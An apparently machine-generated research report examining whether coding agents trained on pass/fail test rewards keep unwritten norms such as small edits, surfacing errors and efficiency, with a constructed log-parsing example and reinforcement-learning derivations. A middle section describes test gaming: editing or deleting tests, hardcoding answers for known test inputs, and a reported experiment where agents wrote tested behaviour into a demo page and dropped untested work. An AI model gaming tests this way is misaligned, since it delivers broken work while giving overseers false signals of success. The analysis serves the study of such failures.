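# Whether coding agents keep the unwritten engineering norms that tests do not check

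## What tests check, and what programmers expect besides

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository, which holds a software project's files and their history. Someone describes a bug or a missing feature, and the agent works in many steps, searching the files, changing some of them, running the program, and finally producing a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Companies that train such agents have to score more patches than people can read, so they rely on tests for much of the scoring.

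A test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite checks only a finite list of inputs, but a program can usually receive an unlimited number, so nearly all of its behaviour goes unchecked. Two programs that give the same results on the listed inputs get the same verdict, even if they behave differently on other inputs or reach their results differently. Castle and Rubeck (2026) point out in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* that a test covers only the behaviour somebody has encoded, and that two patches can produce the same expected output in different ways.

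The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, and had 2,294 tasks left after trial runs. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. The benchmark counts the issue as resolved if the agent's patch applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass. At least one of those tests fails on the old code and passes on the human fix; a median of 51 others check that existing features still work. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the same rule governs SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected. *Knowledge-Centric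 Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend the format to other programming languages and longer tasks. Jimenez and colleagues count it as a merit that a model may depart from the human solution, but the rule also allows departures that no maintainer would welcome.

### Tacit norms

A passing patch is a code change that passes all the tests used for grading. Programmers expect more of a patch than that, and a passing patch can still fall well short in review. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models that would pass 60 to 80 percent of restructuring tasks on tests alone score much lower against a reviewer's criteria. Some of the extra expectations are tacit norms, which are expectations about code that competent programmers share but that appear in neither the task description nor the tests.

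Programmers know without reading a contribution guide that a program should not conceal its own failures, but they have to learn the rules specific to a project. Agents break both kinds of norm in much the same way. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe an agent that extended a feature of Jinja, a Python library for text templates. Its patch passed 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. In Tiktoken, a library that cuts text into tokens, existing code repairs a certain kind of malformed character before encoding it. An agent added a second route to the encoder without the repair, and its code passed all 18 checks. An excellent programmer new to either project could make the same mistakes.

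There are many tacit norms. Three of them lend themselves to measurement, and each has a practical reason behind it.

The first norm is to change no more than the task needs. Every change has to be reviewed, usually by someone who knows the code less well than its author. *Small CLs*, a page in Google's public review guide, says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for one change and 1,000 is usually too large, and it allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone. It also advises keeping restructuring separate from bug fixes. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, has the same rule, partly so that a faulty behaviour change can be reverted without also reverting the restructuring. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) adds that small patches preserve design choices that nobody wrote down and lower the risk of breaking something the tests don't cover.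 It defines over-editing as changing more code than the fix requires in a patch that works. In one of its tasks, a one-line correction passes all five tests, and so does a patch by GPT-5.4 that deletes five lines and inserts 60.

The norm applies to features as well as fixes. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of engineering judgment, a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and 267 tests and four browser tests passed. The app now had two code paths for one feature, so anyone who changes that feature later has to check both.

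Programmers also expect code not to hide errors. *The Zen of Python* (Peters, 2004) gives both the rule and its exception: "Errors should never pass silently. Unless explicitly silenced." An error that surfaces at once points to its cause, whereas a hidden one turns up later as wrong data somewhere else. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Of the 48 failures that were catastrophic, meaning they affected most or all users, 92 percent came from bad handling of non-fatal errors that the software had explicitly signalled. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, the fault in the error handler was trivial. Some handlers were empty or only wrote a log message, some caught too broad a class of errors and shut down the whole cluster,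 and some still contained a "TODO". The percentages may not carry over to less demanding kinds of software, but the study shows that people who build production systems also break the norm they expect others to follow.

The last of the three is efficiency, which means code should not waste time or memory. Waste is hard to notice on small inputs. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, went down for 34 minutes in July 2016. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) quotes the operators' explanation that a search pattern for trimming spaces from the ends of lines ran on a post with about 20,000 consecutive spaces followed by another character. The search started at the first space, scanned to the end of the run, failed, started again at the second space, and so on, for about 200 million checks. On an ordinary post, the same pattern takes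 very little time. Cloudflare (2019), which carries web traffic for other companies, traced an outage of its core services to a similar search pattern in a firewall update.

### A constructed example

The function below is a made-up example. It takes the lines of a server log, each ending in a response time in milliseconds, and returns the average response time. Its loop stops one line too early. Three tests, all with short, well-formed logs, expose the bug because the function returns 0, 50 and 10 instead of 50, 200 and 30.

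```python
def mean_ms(lines):                      # a line: "GET /home 120"
    total, i, last = 0, 0, len(lines) - 1
    while i < last:                      # wrong bound: skips the last line
        total += int(lines[i].split()[-1])
        i += 1
    return total / len(lines)

assert mean_ms(["GET /a 50"]) == 50
assert mean_ms(["GET /a 100", "GET /b 300"]) == 200
assert mean_ms(["GET /a 10", "GET /b 20", "GET /a 60"]) == 30
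```

Here are four patches that pass all three tests.

```python
# One-token fix: "<" becomes "<=", and nothing else changes
    while i <= last:

# Full rewrite
def mean_ms(lines):
    times = []
    for line in lines:
        fields = line.strip().split(" ")
        times.append(int(fields[-1]))
    return sum(times) / len(times)

# Catch-all patch
def mean_ms(lines):
    try:
        total, i, last = 0, 0, len(lines) - 1
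        while i <= last:
            total += int(lines[i].split()[-1])
            i += 1
        return total / len(lines)
    except:
        return 0

# Quadratic patch
def mean_ms(lines):
    total, rest = 0, lines
    while rest:
        total += int(rest[0].split()[-1])
        rest = rest[1:]                  # copies the list of remaining lines
    return total / len(lines)
```

The full rewrite is tidy and arguably easier to read than the original, but it splits each line only at spaces, while the old code split at any whitespace. The function therefore crashes on tab-separated logs that it used to handle. A reviewer would have to read every line of the rewrite closely to catch this, whereas the one-token fix has no such change to look for.

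The catch-all patch contains a catch-all handler, which intercepts every error and lets the program continue. Given a log with a million good lines and one that ends in "timeout", the patch reports an average of 0 milliseconds, which looks like a very fast server on a monitoring screen. The one-token fix stops on the same log with a message that quotes the word "timeout". OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns that Python's bare "except" even intercepts the user's attempt to halt the program with Ctrl+C.

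The quadratic patch copies the remaining list each time it moves to the next line, so it copies n(n−1)/2 entries for a log of n lines. That is 3 entries for the three-line log in the longest test, about 200 million for 20,000 lines (the same calculation as in the Stack Overflow example), and about 500 billion for a million lines.

Better tests would catch some of these problems. The rewrite would fail a test on a log with tabs, the catch-all patch would fail a test that expects an error for a damaged line, and the quadratic patch would fail a test that sets a time limit on a very long log. But if someone fixed the rewrite's tab problem, it would behave like the one-token fix on every log, so no test that runs the program could distinguish them. The size of a change depends on how the new code differs from the old, not on what the program does when it runs, so measuring it requires comparing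 the two versions.

### What each stage of training has to go on

Developers usually train a coding agent in stages, and the information about these four patches differs from stage to stage.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) in a very large body of text and code. This stage uses no tests. Every visible detail of the code matters because the model is trained to predict each token, and for this training the four patches differ in how often people write similar code in similar places. The model learns both the norms and breaches of them, including handlers of the kind that Yuan and colleagues catalogued, according to how often each appears in human code.

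Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, includes fine-tuning on examples, where the model learns to reproduce a worked answer to each task. Jimenez and colleagues did this on a small scale alongside their benchmark. They gathered 19,000 issues from 37 other projects, with the human changes that resolved them, and trained two open models to generate the human patch from the issue and the relevant files. They did not require those changes to come with tests. If the maintainer in the constructed example merged the one-token fix, this kind of training raises the probability of that patch, token by token, and lowers that of the other three, although all four pass the tests. This training is only as good as the human patches, which are not always small. The reference solutions in SWE-bench average 32.8 changed lines.

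In reinforcement learning the model writes its own patches, receives a number for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher numbers. With a pass/fail reward the number depends only on whether the tests pass, say 1 if they all do and 0 otherwise. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes r for the reward and π for the policy, which here is the model seen as a probability distribution over the patches it may produce for a task. The quantity that training tries to raise is then

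expected reward = Σ π(patch) · r(patch) = the total probability of all passing patches.

The four patches have equal weight in this sum, so a model scores 1 whether it always writes the one-token fix or always writes the catch-all patch. The score does not depend on how the model divides probability among passing patches, though training may still shift that division.

### Tampering is a different failure

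An agent can also get a good score dishonestly. It could change the expected values in the three tests, delete the tests, or add code that recognises the three test logs and returns 50, 200 and 30 for them. The agent would then get a passing score without fixing the bug. Locking the test files or keeping their contents secret prevents much of this, but it would not prevent the catch-all patch, which fixed the bug without changing any tests.

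*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports an experiment in which tampering could not explain the result. Two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library in a different programming framework. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could execute the 222 tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of those 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of the eleven, the agent had written at least some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. Those seven runs broke the written request for a reusable library, which is worse than breaking a tacit norm.

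The milder cases are more relevant here. When Claude had no access to the tests, it wrote its own unit tests and a file for publishing the library in all three runs. When it had access, it did neither in any of six runs, even where the library was sound. Ma and colleagues conclude that whatever the tests do not score "becomes optional". However, there were only three runs for each combination of agent and condition, and the instructions changed along with the access. The experiment also varied what already trained agents could run while they worked, not how they were trained. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the tendency comes from post-training or from something more intrinsic to the models.

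### Two rival claims

There are two obvious answers to whether coding agents keep unwritten norms. According to the inheritance claim, agents learn these norms from human code in pretraining and keep them, because a reward that does not score a norm does not push the model to abandon it. The erosion claim is that training on a pass/fail reward gradually removes the norms, because the score does nothing to preserve them as training shifts the model towards whatever passes.

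A catch-all handler in an agent's patch is not evidence that pass/fail training caused the habit, because people write such handlers too and the model could have learned it from pretraining alone. Better evidence would come from comparing the same model before and after pass/fail training, on tasks where a patch can pass whether or not it keeps the norm.

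## What pretraining on human code passes on

Language models "distill years of accumulated programming expertise" from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). That is the inheritance claim in brief. As an argument about coding agents it needs four premises:

1. Human code records the norms.
2. Next-token prediction learns any regularity that lowers its loss, which is the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next.
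3. A pretrained model therefore keeps the norms even when nobody asks it to.
4. Later training leaves the norms in place.

The erosion claim denies premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 concern pretraining alone, and all three hold only in part.

### Code is predictable

The classic evidence for premises 1 and 2 is older than large language models. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, asked whether code has the kind of statistical regularity that engineers already exploited in speech recognition and translation. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it, simply by counting. A 4-gram model estimates the probability that token d follows tokens a, b and c as

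p(d | a b c) = count(a b c d) / count(a b c followed by any token).

A programmer who sees "for(i=0;i<10" expects ";i++) {" next, and in a large body of code the counts favour the same continuation. To score a model on code outside its training data, Hindle and colleagues used cross-entropy, the average number of bits per token:

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(token i | the tokens before it).

One bit corresponds to a coin toss, and 8 bits to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens. For English text, the figure fell from about 10 bits when the model used no context to just under 8 with the longest contexts. For ten Java projects, it was far lower, below 2 bits in some cases. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) gives the usual gap as 3 to 4 bits, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

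Java's simple grammar does not fully explain this. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) adjusted for grammar in several ways and still found Java more repetitive than English. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. Each project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's, a difference that their shared grammar can't explain. So projects have patterns of their own, and even a model that counts short runs of tokens can learn some of them.

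*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) showed that these habits include norms for naming and layout. The paper distinguishes written rules from "mores", the unspoken common practice of a project, which is close to what this report means by a tacit norm. The researchers built a tool, Naturalize, that works without a list of rules. It takes a name in a piece of code, collects names that the project uses in similar places, and ranks them with an n-gram model. Its top suggestions for names were 94 percent accurate. The researchers also used it to write 18 patches for five open-source projects, and the maintainers accepted 14.

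Allamanis and colleagues call their method "descriptive, not prescriptive", and the same is true of pretraining, which minimizes the same kind of loss with a neural network and a much longer context. If programmers let an error surface 90 percent of the time at a certain kind of place in a program and swallow it 10 percent of the time, a model that gives the two options equal probability has an average loss of 1 bit per choice. The loss is lowest, at 0.47 bits, when the model gives swallowing the error a probability of exactly 10 percent. Low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely token, would make the model follow this norm more often than people do, but it would also make the model worse than people wherever breaking a norm is the more common practice.

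There is some evidence that faulty code is in the minority. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) compared buggy code from ten Java projects with the corresponding fixes and found the buggy code harder to predict. A model that favors probable code would therefore somewhat favor the correct version. But code can break an unwritten norm and still be predictable, as with the familiar pattern of a bare "except" followed by "return 0".

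Premise 2 is also too strong. Learning a rare regularity lowers the average loss very little, and a model with limited data may never learn it. Hindle and colleagues give the example of an n-gram model of three-token sequences, which has a trillion probabilities to estimate if the vocabulary is 10,000 tokens. Neural networks share what they learn between similar contexts, which helps a great deal, but a convention that appears in a handful of files still has little effect on the model.

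### An uneven record

Premise 1 holds better for some norms than for others. Names, layout and error handling are visible in every finished file, including the places where programmers chose not to handle errors. In the dataset of *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025), about 3 percent of the human reference solutions contain explicit exception handling. A model that had learned that rate would seldom add a handler on similar tasks. The figure describes one dataset, and large production systems surely need more handlers.

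Finished files don't show how the code got that way. In an example from Allamanis and colleagues, a Microsoft developer submitted a class with parameters called "res" and "str". A reviewer objected, and the version that entered the project has "queryResults" and "queryStrings", with no sign of the objection. About a third of the code reviews they examined contained feedback on conventions, so a good part of the evidence of how programmers enforce them is in review threads. A model trained on the files alone can learn that programmers use clear names, but only the threads show that reviewers send code back over unclear ones.

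A finished file doesn't show whether people kept their changes to it small. After a maintainer merges the one-token fix to the log function in the constructed example, the file contains a loop with "<=", and nobody can tell whether the author changed one character or retyped the whole function. Only the commit history, which records the lines each change added and removed, shows the difference. A model is trained on that evidence only if its developers include commit histories in the training data, and those histories also contain many commits in which people changed more than they had to.

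Running time is hardly visible in text either. The line that makes the quadratic patch slow, "rest = rest[1:]", looks the same whether the list has three entries or a million. A model can learn idioms that indirectly reflect the norm, such as experienced programmers' choices of data structure or comments that warn about a slow call, but the file doesn't record how long the program took. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) concludes that model-written code has inefficiencies similar to those of human code, which is roughly what we would expect if models learned the norm from such incomplete evidence.

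Human code also contains plenty of bad practice, including empty error handlers like those that Yuan and colleagues found. Hindle and colleagues cite an earlier large study in which surprisingly long fragments of code kept recurring. Some of that repetition is shared idiom and some is presumably copy and paste, which reviewers count as a fault, but learning to predict either one lowers a model's training loss.

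### Imitation depends on the context

The main objection to the argument is to premise 3. Pretraining rewards a model for matching whatever usually follows the code in front of it, whether or not that is good practice.

Suppose the 10 percent of errors swallowed in the example above are mostly in careless files. Three quarters of files are careful, with 2 percent of errors swallowed, and the rest are careless, with 34 percent swallowed. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of file can do no better than an average loss of 0.47 bits per choice, while one that does can reach 0.34. Training therefore favours a model that writes code as careful or careless as the file it is working in.

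Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested for this in Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. They used 158 short Python exercises and wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 of them. These solutions ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer, for example because a loop was off by one. The prompt for each new exercise began with three correctly solved exercises, three exercises with buggy solutions, or no examples.

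Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. With no examples in the prompt, Codex still did worse than after correct ones. This last result bears most directly on premise 3, because it shows that Codex by default wrote worse code than it could.

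Chen and colleagues think the model's unfamiliarity with buggy prompts played little part in the result, since GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the result to "unwanted imitation": in the training data, buggy code is likely to precede more buggy code. It also reports that larger Codex models wrote more correct code in every condition, although the gap between clean and buggy prompts widened.

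The experiment measured bugs, which tests can catch. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the model would write code full of catch-all handlers after seeing three examples of it, though that is a natural guess.

Later experiments put the flaw closer to the code that the model has to write. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the models CodeGen and InCoder had to finish functions whose first part contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share they solved fell from 41–55 percent to 0.5–3 percent. Imitation is only one possible reason for the drop. The models often wrote their usual completion as if the first part were sound, and a model could fail to notice a bug in this way even if it had only ever seen good code.

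In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code that came before each of 546 real bugs in open-source Java projects. They compared the next line each model wrote with both the faulty line and its later correction. On average a model produced about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151). Of the buggy lines, 44 percent were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o, the newest of OpenAI's models in the study, 83 percent were. The code before the faulty line was ordinary project code, so poor surrounding code cannot explain much of this. Guo and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized old buggy versions, which remain in public histories next to the fixes. It is also possible that anyone would be prone to the same mistake at some of these places in the code, and under either explanation the models would be inheriting human mistakes.

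These models are all old. There appears to be no published test of 2026 models with deliberately flawed code in the prompt, so the size of the effect in current agents is unknown. The effect matters in practice because an agent reads much of the repository before it changes anything. If the tendency persists, agents would follow norms best in projects that already follow them and would add more violations elsewhere.

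### Model-written code in the training data

Premise 1 is about human code, but public repositories now also contain code that models wrote. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 50,000 Python samples, had it generate a new training set, and trained the next model on that set. It repeated this for ten generations, and performance declined steadily.

Researchers call this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage in which rare patterns disappear and a later one in which the whole output narrows. The early stage would be the greater concern for tacit norms, because it might remove a rule that only one project follows, or the rare case where silencing an error is right, while a naming style shared by millions of files would easily persist. This is an extrapolation, since the account concerns generative models in general and none of these studies measured norms.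 The ten-generation experiment is also harsher than ordinary practice, in which new data is added to the old. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) cites work in which keeping the original human data in the mix considerably reduced the damage.

Recent base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining, may have learned from other models' output as well as from human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean case because this possibility can't be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama. If a recent base model wraps everything in exception handlers, it may have learned to do so from code written by an older, post-trained model.

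### Base models against their post-trained versions

Premise 4 requires a comparison of the same model before and after post-training. The nearest is *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which compares the base and instruct versions of two open model families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Developers make the instruct versions by training the base models further on pairs of requests and answers. The models had to fill a gap in existing code (infilling) or continue it (completion). For one mid-sized model from each family, two of the researchers read 50 failed answers per version on each benchmark and sorted them by type of error. The table gives the percentage of failures they attributed to extra or redundant code.

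| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base → instruct | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | 10 → 48 | 42 → 94 |
| ClassEval Infilling | 2 → 4 | 0 → 4 |
| SAFIM (infilling) | 22 → 22 | 10 → 58 |
| ClassEval Completion | 6 → 48 | 34 → 98 |
| BigCodeBench Complete | 0 → 6 | 16 → 22 |

The share never falls, and it rises steeply in several rows. But it covers only failed answers, so it leaves out any that were too long and still passed. A cruder measure that covers all answers is the proportion with a line that opens a function or class definition. Among DeepSeek-Coder's infilling answers, this proportion rose from about 1 percent in the base models to between 13 and 17 percent in the instruct models. In completion tasks, it rose for the two larger models and fell for the smallest.

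This seems to count against premise 4, since adding unneeded code resembles over-editing, but there is a more mundane explanation. Infilling relies on special markers for where the gap begins and ends, and Chang and colleagues note that a model may lose its ability to use them during instruction tuning. A model that can no longer tell where to stop will write redundant code whatever it has learned about good practice. This explanation fits completion less well, because completion uses no such markers, although the model still has to work out where to stop.

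How much damage instruction tuning does also depends heavily on what goes into it, which developers rarely publish. When Chang and colleagues tuned the Qwen base model on two public datasets, its score on HumanEval Infilling fell from 71.0 to 70.1, while the official instruct version scores 61.9.

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports scores that seem to show the opposite, but they do not mean that the base model it tested writes ugly code. Another language model rated answers from 0 to 10. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 1.3 for readability and 1.5 for coding style, while the instruct version scored 8.4 and 7.3. But the base version also scored only 1.1 for following instructions. Base models continue a text and are poor at answering requests, so the judge may have had little to rate.

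The same study also reports efficiency scores, which depend less on a judge's taste. On a benchmark that compares the speed of solutions with that of reference solutions, the Qwen base model scored 63.4 percent and the instruct model 71.1 percent. This is modest evidence that not all post-training weakens norms. For Llama 3 8B, the base model scored 6.5 percent and the instruct model 57.4 percent. That base model solved 37 percent of a set of ordinary exercises, so part of its low score probably comes from how the benchmark presents its tasks.

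Post-training also makes a model's answers more uniform. *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* (2024) found that solutions to the same problem resembled each other 26 percent more in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, partly because the tuned models reused the same function and variable names. Uniform naming is useful within one project, but across projects it could conflict with the local conventions that Hindle and colleagues found. The study did not look at that.

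Fewer comparisons involve reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested code models before and after training on human preferences, and found that pass rates fell in small models and rose in large ones. It did not compare how the models wrote the code, and the reward came from people's preferences about text rather than from tests.

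No published study appears to compare a base model with its reinforcement-trained version on error handling or edit size, and the inheritance claim depends on that comparison. Because base models have trouble following requests, a fair test could give both models the same unfinished file with no request, and count catch-all handlers and needless lines only in the completions that pass the tests.

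## How a pass/fail reward acts on habits it does not score

The mathematics of reinforcement learning predicts much about what such a comparison would find. The prediction depends mainly on whether a habit changes the chance of passing and how far training lets the model move from where it started.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If a single output scores highest, that policy produces it every time. They cite studies in which models lost fluency and variety in this way, on tasks from translation to code generation.

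A common remedy is a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Here y is an output, such as a patch, and π₀ is the starting model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs and grows as those probabilities move apart. The number β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

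*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines:

1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero: r(y) − β( log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0.
3. Rearrange: log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant.
4. Exponentiate: π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

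The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories, so the result also covers an agent that searches files and runs programs before it submits a patch.

With a pass/fail reward, the formula multiplies every passing output by exp(1/β) and every failing one by exp(0), which is 1. At β = 0.05 the first factor is about 485 million, so failing outputs almost vanish from any task that the starting model could sometimes solve. For two passing patches a and b, the factor and Z both cancel:

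π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b).

If the starting model wrote the one-token fix to the log function nine times as often as the catch-all patch, the trained model would too. Repeated updates needn't change this ratio. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, in its idealized scheme, each update only changes the weight of correct responses relative to incorrect ones.

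This is the best theoretical argument for the inheritance claim. But it concerns individual outputs on one task, while a habit is a class of outputs. That class can gain probability if its members pass more often than the alternatives.

### A habit that passes slightly more often

Suppose a model adds a catch-all handler to 10 percent of its patches. Patches with the handler pass 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for patches without it, perhaps because the handler sometimes prevents a crash during a test. These numbers are invented, and the calculations based on them below are idealized.

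Pure conditioning on passing discards every failing patch and keeps the rest in proportion. Of 1,000 patches, 100 have the handler and 55 of those pass. Of the other 900, 450 pass. The handler's share rises from 10 percent to 55/505, or 10.9 percent. Its odds rise by a factor of 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and further training can't raise them again because every remaining patch passes.

A model can reach this result only if it learns which of its patches will pass. If it can't predict this and controls only whether to add the handler, whether the patch then passes is effectively random for the model. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the best policy generates exactly the reweighted distribution when the policy determines the whole outcome. If chance also plays a part, exact reweighting would also require changing the odds of the chance events, which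 no policy can do.

The best policy then has to go by averages. In the version of the formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the exponent holds an action's expected reward. The model multiplies the probability of using the handler by exp(0.55/β) and the probability of leaving it out by exp(0.50/β), so the odds of the handler change by a factor of

exp(0.55/β) / exp(0.50/β) = exp(0.05/β).

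At β = 0.05, the factor is 2.7, and the handler's share rises from 10 to 23 percent. At β = 0.01, the factor is 148, and the share reaches 94 percent.

Moving the share from 10 to 94 percent raises the overall pass rate by 4.2 percentage points. The move has a KL divergence of about 1.96, so the KL penalty is equivalent to 2.0 points at β = 0.01 and 9.8 points at β = 0.05. The gain exceeds the penalty only at the lower β, so the model makes the move only there.

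The exact figures also depend on the form of the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) solves the problem for competing strategies with the KL divergence reversed. Its formula gives the handler 32 percent at β = 0.05 and 82 percent at β = 0.01. With either form of the penalty, the result depends on the gap in pass rates divided by β.

The gap in pass rates could also come from a few unusual tasks. Suppose the model can solve half of all tasks with or without the handler, 5 percent only with it, and 45 percent not at all. The pass rates are again 55 percent with the handler and 50 percent without it. A model that recognizes the unusual tasks would use the handler on nearly all of them and still on 10 percent of the rest, for an overall share of 14.5 percent. A model that can't recognize them would use the handler at the same rate on all tasks, and the factor would again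 be exp(0.05/β). Real agents presumably fall in between, since they can run code and see some failures before they submit.

### Training without a penalty

Without a penalty there is no price to stop the habit from spreading. The simplest model of what happens is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. It makes each option's share grow in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If h is the handler's share, then

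d/dt log( h / (1 − h) ) = 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05.

The left side is the growth rate of the handler's log-odds, the logarithm of its odds. They grow in proportion to the 5-point gap and to training time. If the handler starts in 10 percent of patches, it appears in half of all patches at t = 44 and in 90 percent at t = 88. One unit of t does not equal a fixed number of training steps, because the number depends on the learning rate.

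In this model, stopping training at time t has the same effect as training to the optimum with a penalty of β = 1/t. The handler has a probability of 23 percent at t = 20 and 94 percent at t = 100. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly observes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen level.

The calculation assumes that the model controls only the habit, that the two pass rates stay fixed, that there is no sampling noise, and that training follows the replicator equation. The assumption of fixed pass rates is probably the weakest. If the model learns to solve nearly every task without the handler, the gap between the rates closes and the habit stops growing. The gap could also widen if training teaches the model to use the handler more cleverly.

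The last assumption is false for ordinary training. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation too, but calls it an idealized simplification chosen because it is easy to solve. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives what plain gradient ascent does to a softmax policy, which turns a raw score for each option into a probability. Each raw score changes at a rate of

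(the option's share) × (its reward − the average reward).

For two options, the log-odds then grow at 2h(1 − h) times the replicator rate, or 0.18 times that rate when h is 10 percent. A rare habit takes longer to catch on, and growth slows again as its share nears 100 percent, but the handler still eventually becomes nearly universal if the gap persists.

### Selection and drift

The calculations so far describe selection, in which training spreads a habit because it helps patches pass. Selection can remove a norm or protect one. If large rewrites tend to break existing features and so fail the tests, selection favours small changes even though nobody scores size.

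Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a model on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model switched to writing Python-like code with a made-up result instead of just inserting the word, and its accuracy collapsed. So selection during training can spread a whole way of working even when the reward responds to one small feature of it.

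Drift is what happens to a habit that makes no difference to passing. The penalized optimum predicts no drift at all, but training may never reach that optimum. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out how the mix of passing outputs changes under gradient ascent with no penalty. They divide passing outputs into correct ones and wrong ones that the checker accepts. Their derivation relies only on both kinds getting the same reward, so it applies equally to patches that keep a norm (K), patches that break it (B) and patches that fail (F):

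d/dt log( q / (1 − q) ) = p(1 − p) · [ (s_B − s_K)·(s_K − s_F) + q·|s_B − s_K|² ].

Here p is the pass rate, q is the share of passing patches that break a norm, and each s is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of that kind of patch fastest.

The first term in the brackets exists because all outputs share the same parameters. An update that moves the model from failing patches towards norm-keeping ones may favour norm-breaking ones even more, or do the opposite. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because patches that are already common contribute more to each update. Moya and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop.

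In the simplest case, there is one patch of each kind, each with its own raw score, and the formula simplifies to p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below one half. The more common passing patch gains on the other, although both earn the same reward. Suppose a model starts with 45 percent norm-keeping, 5 percent norm-breaking and 50 percent failing patches, so that q is 10 percent. Under the equations, q falls to 5 percent when the pass rate reaches 84 percent, and to 1 percent when it reaches about 99 percent.

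Drift of this kind would strengthen a norm that the agent usually keeps and weaken one that it usually breaks. In this simple model, however, individual patches compete rather than habits, so a stock handler that the agent always words identically could beat a better practice that it words in fifty different ways. Because real training samples a limited number of patches, chance also makes a neutral habit slightly more or less common at each step.

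A KL penalty restrains drift, provided it covers the whole distribution. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a narrower penalty on only the split between good and bad outputs, and finds that it does not restrain drift in how the model divides probability within each group.

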